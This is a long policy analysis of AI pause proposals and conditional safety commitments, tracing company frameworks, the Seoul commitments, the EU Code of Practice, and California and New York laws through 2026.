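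Leahy and Gabe also called this behaviour lying, a charge that is harder to defend. As another reader pointed out, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 as long as they don't hide their preference. Karnofsky and Christiano both published their preferences. A third reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI companies believed that progress should stop, because if they did not, their silence only reflected disagreement. But even an honest endorsement of a second-best policy can make the best one less likely if politicians remember only the endorsement. Karnofsky worried that people might mistake his silence for opposition, and thought that somebody should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how much the public would support it.

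The importance of this effect depends on how likely a pause was. Suppose a pessimist values the commitment at 4.5 and a pause at 20, in the invented units of the earlier example. If open campaigning would give a pause a 40 percent chance and otherwise achieve nothing, campaigning is worth 8. Endorsing the commitment secures at least 4.5 but lowers the chance of a pause, so it is the better choice only if that chance falls by less than about 17 percentage points. If the chance was below the earlier break-even point of 22.5 percent, the pessimist should endorse the commitment even if that rules out a pause. Conjecture's argument therefore has to show both that experts influence what is feasible and that greater candour would have made a pause reasonably likely.

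Christiano argued in a comment on his own post that feasibility counted against the pause advocates. He did not know whether the world would accept even a conditional pause once tests had found real danger, but he thought it much more feasible at that point, especially if safety standards already existed. Advocates of an immediate, indefinite pause had to be far more optimistic than he was about what governments would do. If the world would stop on the evidence of 2023, it should be even more willing to stop on stronger evidence. The best answer for pause advocates is that political will can also shrink as companies grow richer and governments come to depend on them.

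### Opposite lessons from three years of weak political will

Karnofsky later gave that answer some support in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that scaling policies had appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation seemed roughly at their peak. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading AI researchers had recently begun to warn of catastrophe, and within months, at a British government summit, King Charles compared AI to the invention of fire. Anyone who projected that progress forward would have expected 2026 to look very different.

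Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that people worried about AI had chosen the wrong plan. He recalled that in about 2023 some of them, including him, wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for direct limits, such as caps on the computing power used in training. Instead, he estimated, about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding moved to work on evaluations and company commitments that governments might later adopt, though another participant thought that figure too high. He thought governments had since shown more interest in rules that affect companies immediately than in rules that depend on capability tests. His examples of rules with immediate effect were the EU's AI Act, the liability provisions in a Californian bill called SB 1047, and a moratorium on data centres proposed by Bernie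 Sanders, an independent US senator. He also said he had not heard a single convincing proposal for connecting a capability test to a law.

Karnofsky thought the same three years counted more heavily against an immediate pause. He conceded that some of the original hopes for scaling policies now looked untenable. But governments had at most required developers to report large training runs, and he had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of those runs. Meanwhile, testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding matching protections had changed how companies behaved and influenced some legislation.

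He also thought, in hindsight, that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one, because the world would have lost opportunities to study more capable models while avoiding almost no catastrophic risk. He had favoured an immediate pause in 2023 partly because nobody could rule out that a slightly larger model would be dangerous. The models of the next few years turned out less dangerous than he had feared. This favours waiting for evidence, but it does not show that waiting was the right decision when nobody could know how those models would turn out.

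Habryka replied that he had never thought a sudden pause was feasible in 2023, and that a short one would have been useful mainly as preparation for later ones. Given a free choice, he would have stopped AI development at roughly the level of capabilities he now expected in early 2027. But because nobody was close to arranging a global pause within a year, he favoured stopping as soon as possible. In the meantime he wanted measures such as liability, audits, chip taxes and data centre limits, which he would judge by how much they slowed progress now and made it easier to slow later. Karnofsky objected that this compared a wide range of regulation with one narrow proposal, and he thought the conditional approach had achieved more in a like-for-like comparison.

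They were partly arguing about which kinds of policy to compare. Karnofsky was right that explicit attempts to slow AI development had made no progress by February 2026. But he wrote in the same post that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under specified conditions, so the conditional pause, which was supposed to be achievable, had not become law either. Its supporters had made progress on testing and disclosure, which ask much less of a company than stopping does. If Habryka's estimate is roughly right, the conditional approach had achieved more partly because it had received most of the effort.

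### The calls to slow down in 2026

Much of this changed within a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in September that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer. He was proposing a slowdown rather than a pause, and it did not depend on a model crossing a threshold. Christiano had similarly suggested in 2023 that governments might limit how fast the computing power behind the leading models could grow, to give society more time to adapt.

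Congress did not act at first. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a much more ambitious plan. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development until the department was ready, and ban superintelligence.

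The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill's pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills went to committee.

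Hubinger's complaint that pause advocates had no definite proposal does not apply to these bills. The House bill resembles the law that Karnofsky thought would probably be good, and it deals with part of the overhang problem by covering fine-tuning. Its weakness is that the end of the pause depends on a government department rather than on any finding about risk. A president who opposed the law could fill the department's posts quickly and issue weak rules, while an administration that wanted a permanent ban could leave posts empty.

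The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported that the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, demanded a pause. Communities had also voted on about 45 data-centre measures and passed about 33 that restricted data centres, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of how much support a pause has. They do help Habryka's case that governments can slow AI with rules that people support for other reasons.

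Opinion polls provide more direct evidence. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. These figures suggest that acceptance of slower progress extends beyond a small group of worried experts, but they do not show that most people want a halt. Someone who supports safety rules even if they slow development might favour an immediate pause, a conditional one or neither, and the question about the speed of AI progress does not present a trade-off.

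President Trump opposed both slower development and binding regulation. His administration treated AI as a race against China, and his Executive Order 14409 ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models. At the White House, technology executives promised him that they would regulate themselves. In the new Congress, 80,000 Hours counts at least 250 Democrats in the 435-seat House and 56 in the 100-seat Senate. They would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster, which 80,000 Hours thinks they could probably find for an AI bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour.

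### Which kind of slowing gained ground

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for federal law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the proposals included risk assessments before every new training run, compulsory outside testing, and a regulator that could forbid the release of a dangerous model. Amodei also wanted a legal speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that, as a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

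Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered the same day. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes them as saying that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wanted shared standards so that the more careful companies would not lose out. Their proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, something like what Karnofsky had hoped for in 2023. Two days later in the Senate, Sanders called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause.

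| Proposal | What would start the slowdown | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's pause | The law taking effect | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model that advances the frontier | The passage of 14 days |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A capability threshold | Proof that the safeguards are sufficient |

Anthropic's waiting period is unconditional and applies to every frontier model whatever the tests find, but it is also very mild. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had thought Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to 50, but after the second he revised that to 85. He wants the car to stop. He supposed that six more generations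 of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waiting periods would add only 84 days in total.

Competition between the companies also limits what such gestures can achieve. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence to set an example, and that this encouraged others to race too. According to Phillips, Amodei's speed limit immediately drew criticism from the industry. The next day Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, announced a large model that anyone could download and modify. Amodei himself wrote that only a law could ensure that most companies complied.

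Events in 2026 fit Conjecture's theory of public opinion fairly well. Once Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, called openly for slower development, the idea was much harder to dismiss as extreme, and legislators proposed a detailed pause the same month. But Amodei spoke after a summer of rapid progress and reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused damage online. Christiano had expected clearer evidence of danger to make a pause more feasible, so the change fits his theory too. Sanders had also called for a halt to data-centre construction the year before, so he did not need Amodei to speak first in order to propose one for AI development.

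Conditional rules still have the better prospects of becoming law. OpenAI's leaders have proposed them, and 80,000 Hours suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their model weights before training more powerful models, as one of several measures that might attract 70 or more votes in the Senate. This conditional pause could start at once if current security is inadequate. The forecast of Senate support comes from people who want such laws, and no vote has tested it. A veto would also stop a conditional rule, just as it would stop Sanders's bill. In late 2026 the largest obstacle was a president who opposed all binding rules, which gives supporters of a pause less reason to replace their proposal with a milder one.

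## How voluntary commitments were meant to become regulation

Karnofsky did not expect company promises to hold for long without a law behind them. In the Carnegie Endowment paper he wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also pointed out that any given capability becomes cheaper to build over time, so more developers can reach it, including some that have promised nothing. The promises were meant to be the start of a route to regulation, which has roughly five steps:

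1. A few developers publish if-then commitments.
2. They carry out the commitments, learn which tests and protections work, and revise the text.
3. Other companies copy them, while governments and civil society groups publish versions of their own.
4. Standards bodies turn common practice into formal standards, and outside auditors check that companies follow them.
5. Legislators require every developer to do what has proved practical.

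In September 2024 Karnofsky estimated that the learning and copying would take the next one to two years. Formal standards and audits would start to get more emphasis at the end of that time, in late 2025 or 2026. Regulation could follow once the practices were mature enough for formal standards, which he could imagine happening in as little as two years or so, around September 2026. Until then, he thought it was probably too early to require particular commitments, but governments could still give companies incentives to write their own, and could ask them in hearings where their thresholds were.

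Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that it was reasonable to let companies go first because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. But this order leaves the public dependent, for the first few years, on promises that nobody can enforce.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies had begun to copy one another before Karnofsky published his timetable. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same promises. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

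Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company had chosen them. The company would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the thresholds. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

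On paper this is a conditional pause, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals don't pause. The signatories still kept considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Thresholds can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, or the safeguards in place. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

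Many of the signatories met the deadline or came close. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks that existed in August 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve. The December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still lists the same twelve developers, although four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories.

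METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six, including the French developer Mistral, had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not kept their promise to publish, including all three Chinese ones.

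A published framework may also lack parts that an if-then commitment needs. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, but only seven developers had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Two months later Anthropic gave up its promise to halt, which leaves six if none of the others changed its policy. Some later frameworks also address different dangers. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but not the catastrophes Karnofsky had in mind.

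The later steps happened in a different order from the one Karnofsky had expected. By December 2025, METR could quote a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI alongside the companies' own commitments. Independent checking was less advanced. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced outside review of its risk reports, but required it only in certain circumstances, which did not apply to its models at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

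| Step | Karnofsky's expectation in September 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More developers publish commitments | Over the next one to two years | From three to twelve by March 2025, then no growth to December 2025 |
| Formal standards and outside audits | Growing emphasis from late 2025 or 2026 | Independent audits still patchy in July 2026 |
| Regulation | About September 2026 at the earliest | A Californian law and an EU code by December 2025 |

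Legislators therefore acted sooner than Karnofsky had expected, but before auditors and standards bodies had worked out what a good framework contains.

### How a promise might help a law

Legislators hesitate to require something no company has ever done. If a developer has already had a protection in place for a year without serious harm to its business, opponents will find it harder to argue that a law requiring it would ruin the industry. This was one reason Christiano expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier. He thought they would show governments what companies already did, which could inform or justify a rule, and would build procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation need.

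The classifiers in Anthropic's level 3 safeguards are the best example so far of a protection that several companies have shown to be practical. Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced similar ones. But the laws it credits partly to voluntary policies require developers to write and publish frameworks, and none of them requires classifiers.

This mechanism cannot work for the most expensive protections. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which considered security against the most capable state attackers impossible at present and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company cannot demonstrate that a measure is practical if it needs the government's help to attempt it, so legislators who wait for a demonstration will wait indefinitely.

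Anthropic had foreseen part of this problem. It hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. By 2026 Karnofsky was putting more weight on a modest version of the route to regulation, in which companies adopt more and more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, and regulation gradually makes those measures compulsory. That version could produce useful laws, but it is unlikely to produce a conditional pause, since a pause slows companies down by definition.

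Karnofsky had also hoped that voluntary practice would serve as a floor. If political will was strong, legislators would start from what companies already did and ask for more. If it was weak, the voluntary practices might be the best that anyone could get. But legislators who ask only for what companies have shown they can do will write current practice into law and go no further. Karnofsky's experience suggests that this is a real danger. He wrote in 2026 that policymakers cared enormously about which safety practices were feasible without unduly hurting the industry's progress.

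The protection such a law would give depends on whose practice it copies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 percent, which is roughly what a law modelled on the typical framework would score. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54 percent, so even a law that required all of them would fall well short of a full score.

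Christiano thought a published policy would also help outsiders judge whether a company's plans were adequate and press for better ones. He welcomed Anthropic's first policy but called its evaluations extremely rough. He wanted audits that would give outsiders confidence in the company's security, and effective independent oversight of policy changes, which at the time required only publication and the board's approval. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the same policy with British government guidance and recommended risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

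Such criticism has been common since, but companies have been slow to act on some of it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found that leading frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds or did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

Thresholds were also supposed to persuade governments to act, but by Anthropic's account they mostly failed. Christiano's hope was less demanding because it did not require a dramatic test result. He thought voluntary policies would build momentum behind the idea that serious precautions can be necessary.

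### When companies write the first draft

If laws copy company practice, companies get to write much of the law. One reader of Christiano's post accused Anthropic of inventing its own risk management system and ignoring more comprehensive ones that already existed. He thought the company would make things worse if it lobbied governments to enforce its system, and he called this regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules that govern it.

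Karnofsky proposed that government AI safety institutes and civil society groups publish their own thresholds, more ambitious than the companies', so that legislators could compare the two. The British guidance that IAPS used is an example. The proposal is reasonable but limited, because it relies on outsiders to notice what the companies have left out.

Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, thought companies had left out the most important part. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he compared METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates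 how likely and how bad each would be, and makes changes until the risk is below the limit. Afterwards it keeps monitoring the risk and reports to the people who bear it.

The AI policies omit the first of these decisions and start with capabilities. METR's early example of a threshold was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why "most" was the right proportion, and whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of these people could do it. Nobody can answer these questions without a stated limit on risk. He had the same complaint about Anthropic's statement that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the real world by itself, because "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and the difference matters a great deal for a catastrophic risk.

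Campos criticized METR's escape clause more harshly, calling it a white knight clause. He argued that it makes the commitment ineffective because every developer thinks of itself as the responsible one. A law needs such a clause less because it also binds a developer's rivals, at least those within its jurisdiction.

His model for a better approach was nuclear power. The US regulator requires reactors to be designed so that core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants are at about once in a million. By these estimates, the best plants are a hundred times safer than the law requires, so the legal minimum did not keep the industry from doing better. A law that borrowed its thresholds from the AI companies' policies would have no such number for developers to meet or improve on.

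Engineers can make these estimates because they understand how reactors work and fail. Campos acknowledged that nobody could do the same for a large language model but did not accept this as an excuse. Nuclear accidents were also rare and poorly understood in the 1970s, and the industry learned to estimate their likelihood by practising.

The larger difficulty is that a limit on risk brings back the disagreement that if-then commitments were designed to avoid. When Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him for the annual chance that a level 3 model would cause human extinction, some answers were above 1 percent, and they went as high as 5 percent. Many sceptics would have said that the chance was practically zero. If a law had set the limit at one in 10,000, the first group would have demanded an immediate halt and the second would have seen no reason to change anything,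 so the outcome would have depended on whose estimate counted. Campos sensibly proposed that an independent body choose a representative panel of experts to make the estimates, but companies and legislators would then have to accept the panel's answer before knowing what it was. Capability thresholds are cruder and leave the acceptable level of risk unstated, which is partly why people who disagree about that level can agree to them.

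Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling policy", because it implies that scaling will continue, before anyone has run a test. He suggested "voluntary safety commitments". Christiano partly agreed. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not "responsible", and he worried that the name might give a false sense of security, though he cared more about the substance. Governments were already using a similar phrase, since "responsible capability scaling" was on the programme of the British summit in November 2023. But the Seoul signatories later made "safety commitments", and Anthropic is the only one of the twelve developers on METR's list whose policy has "scaling" in its title.

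Campos's more important request was that every such policy state plainly that it was not a recommendation for public policy and refer readers to measures that would be sufficient. Anthropic's 2026 revision does something similar by separating what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This makes it harder for a legislator to mistake one company's promises for an adequate law. But to make that separation, Anthropic moved its most demanding promises into the list of recommendations.

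### Whether promises take the place of laws

A voluntary promise may also give a government a reason not to legislate. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version of these policies by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation. He thought policymakers would probably accept it because it appeared to offer safety without sacrificing capability, and because weak and ambitious policies differed in details that nobody had quantified.

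The British government's behaviour after Seoul gives this fear some support. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether the voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements spoke for themselves and were a historic first. The article also cites a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at the previous summit to let the government test their models before release had not yet given it access. A press office's reply is weak evidence of what a government intends, but it does show how easily a government can point to voluntary promises when asked about legislation.

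A reader who replied to Campos agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but argued that putting them into law early would still make better laws easier to pass later. As AI became more important to the economy, he expected legislators to have many new chances to act in quick succession. The two disagreed about timing, because Campos thought dangerous models would arrive too soon for legislators to correct a bad first law.

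Campos also challenged anyone who promised to start with a weak policy and strengthen it later to name an industry that had done so within five years. The nearest example he could think of was aviation, where it had taken decades and many crashes. Since public authorities regulate both aviation and nuclear power, neither example shows what an industry can achieve by regulating itself. AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They did best on measures such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights, which is one of the two main protections in most if-then commitments.

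Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about voluntary policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He believed the likely alternative was less action of any kind, though he said he was not an expert and was relying partly on the impressions of people who knew more about policy. By February 2026, less than two and a half years after its first policy, Anthropic could point to rules in California, New York and the European Union that had drawn on the principles behind such policies. Voluntary promises had clearly not prevented all legislation, but nobody can know whether those legislators would have passed something stronger, or nothing at all, without them.

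*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, found that a broad consensus on AI regulation might be emerging, but that American states and other countries differed on key definitions and on what the rules should cover. Companies' earlier voluntary commitments may have helped to produce American and European laws, and by 2026 those laws were also improving the commitments. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

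## What laws have taken from company commitments

The laws and codes that Anthropic credits partly to voluntary policies all deal with developers' safety frameworks, but they turn very different amounts of an if-then commitment into a legal duty. Suppose a developer's framework promises to stop training if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the weights are not yet secure. A law could treat that promise in four ways, from the least demanding to the most:

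- **A publication rule** requires the developer to publish a framework. The developer can leave the promise out, or make it and break it, without breaking the law.
- **A compliance rule** also requires the developer to follow the framework it has published. Breaking the promise now breaks the law, but only while the promise is still in the framework.
- **A stop rule** forbids the developer to go ahead while the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. It has to stop even if its framework contains no such promise, but it still decides what "unacceptable" means.
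- **A public threshold** takes that decision away from the developer. A legislature or regulator names the dangerous capability and the protections, and a model with the capability may not proceed without them.

Only a public threshold puts an entire if-then commitment into law. The European Union's stop rule is in a code that companies can decline to sign. California and New York passed compliance rules after trying for stricter ones.

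### The European stop rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail, and its safety and security chapter has nearly the same structure as a company's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text.

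A company that signs the chapter must write a framework that divides each serious risk into tiers, which serve as thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the company's model has not reached. The company also describes in general terms which protections, or mitigations, it would need at each tier.

Before putting a model on the European market, a company tests it, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin to allow for tests that don't reveal everything the model can do, improvements made after testing, and users who get around the safeguards.

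Measure 4.2 contains the stop rule. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must add protections, withhold or recall the model where necessary, and then repeat the whole assessment before going further. In the bioweapon example, the developer would have to act when it foresaw that the model would soon reach the threshold, as Karnofsky also wanted.

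The Code includes some requirements that the early if-then commitments did not. Each company must give the regulator an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies still don't have to agree with one another on these dates. Each must also report in detail why it considers a model's risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

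The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. A developer that wanted to avoid stopping could set its tiers so high that no model would reach them for years. The Code makes this harder. The company must justify how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. Its framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", so it would need a good explanation for a tier far above those of its competitors. It must also give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. But Campos's complaint about company policies also applies to the Code, which sets no figure for acceptable risk. Without one, a regulator could reject an absurdly high tier more easily than one set just high enough to suit the company.

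The Code comes closest to setting a public threshold in its rules on security. An appendix lists protections for a model and its weights, and a company that departs from the list must achieve the same objectives by other means. Every company must plan for theft by insiders as well as outsiders, a point in Anthropic's own policy that its staff had disagreed about. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the duties otherwise apply to advanced models on the European market whether or not tests have found a dangerous capability.

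### Who has to obey the Code

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the stop rule. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

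Meta must still obey the AI Act, which requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance with the Act in some other way. But Meta has not accepted Measure 4.2, and the Act contains no equally explicit rule about when to stop.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 would lose its easiest way of showing that it complied with the Act, but the Commission could fine it only after establishing that it had broken the Act itself.

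The Commission may find it difficult to stop work on a model that is still in training. The Code's stop rule covers development, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission is therefore much better able to keep a dangerous model away from European customers than to halt a training run in California. This gap is serious because thieves can steal a model's weights before it goes on sale.

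Enforcement also takes staff. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or refine that limit, expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and expand the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody had the job of following frontier developments. A regulator in that position will find it hard to dispute a developer's account of what its model can do.

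### How California and New York gave up their stop rules

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

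This was stricter than the European stop rule because a court could have overruled the developer on which risks were unreasonable. The bill still did not set a public threshold, because it did not name particular capabilities or protections.

Anthropic's own policy at the time promised to pause under stated conditions, but the company was uneasy about letting the state enforce such precautions before any harm had occurred. In July 2024 it asked legislators to rely instead on liability after a catastrophe. After they amended the bill, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

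Newsom's first objection also applies to much of what came later. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But it requires much less of them than the vetoed bill did. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply mitigations, secure unreleased weights, and take their assessments into account when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

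SB 53 requires a developer to do what its own framework says. If the framework promises a halt and the developer carries on, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that has promised only to consider the test results carefully can release the model once it has done so.

New York's law changed in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some features of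 its own, including a new office within its Department of Financial Services and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What triggers the main duties | Maximum penalty | Does it compel a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Starting to train such a model; releasing it | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
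| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Checkpoints during development; release in the EU; serious incidents | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Passing both limits | $1 million per violation | Only if the developer's framework does |
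| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Passing the limits, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the developer's framework does |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies that signed | Signing | None | No |

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than even a publication rule because it is not law. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by leading technology companies to police themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could help show whether a company follows its own framework, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the accord.

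Federal law could still pre-empt, or override, the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asking his advisers to recommend legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 was not cancelled, and in autumn 2026 the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January. If Congress does override the state laws, much depends on what replaces them. If a regulator set the industry-wide capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, they would be public thresholds, and so stricter than anything California or New York requires. A federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode all state laws would prevent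 any state from going further.

### Rewriting a framework to remove a halt

The difference between a compliance rule and a stop rule matters most when a developer no longer wants to keep its promise. Suppose the developer in the bioweapon example has annual revenue of $10 billion, is subject to SB 53 and has signed the European Code. Tests show that its next model is close to the threshold, and securing the weights will take a year. The developer deletes the promise to stop from its framework and continues training.

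SB 53 lets a company change its framework without anyone's permission. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it might train for another month before the public learns of the change. The law sets no standard that the justification has to meet. The new framework must still describe thresholds and mitigations, but it can treat a crossed threshold as one consideration among several.

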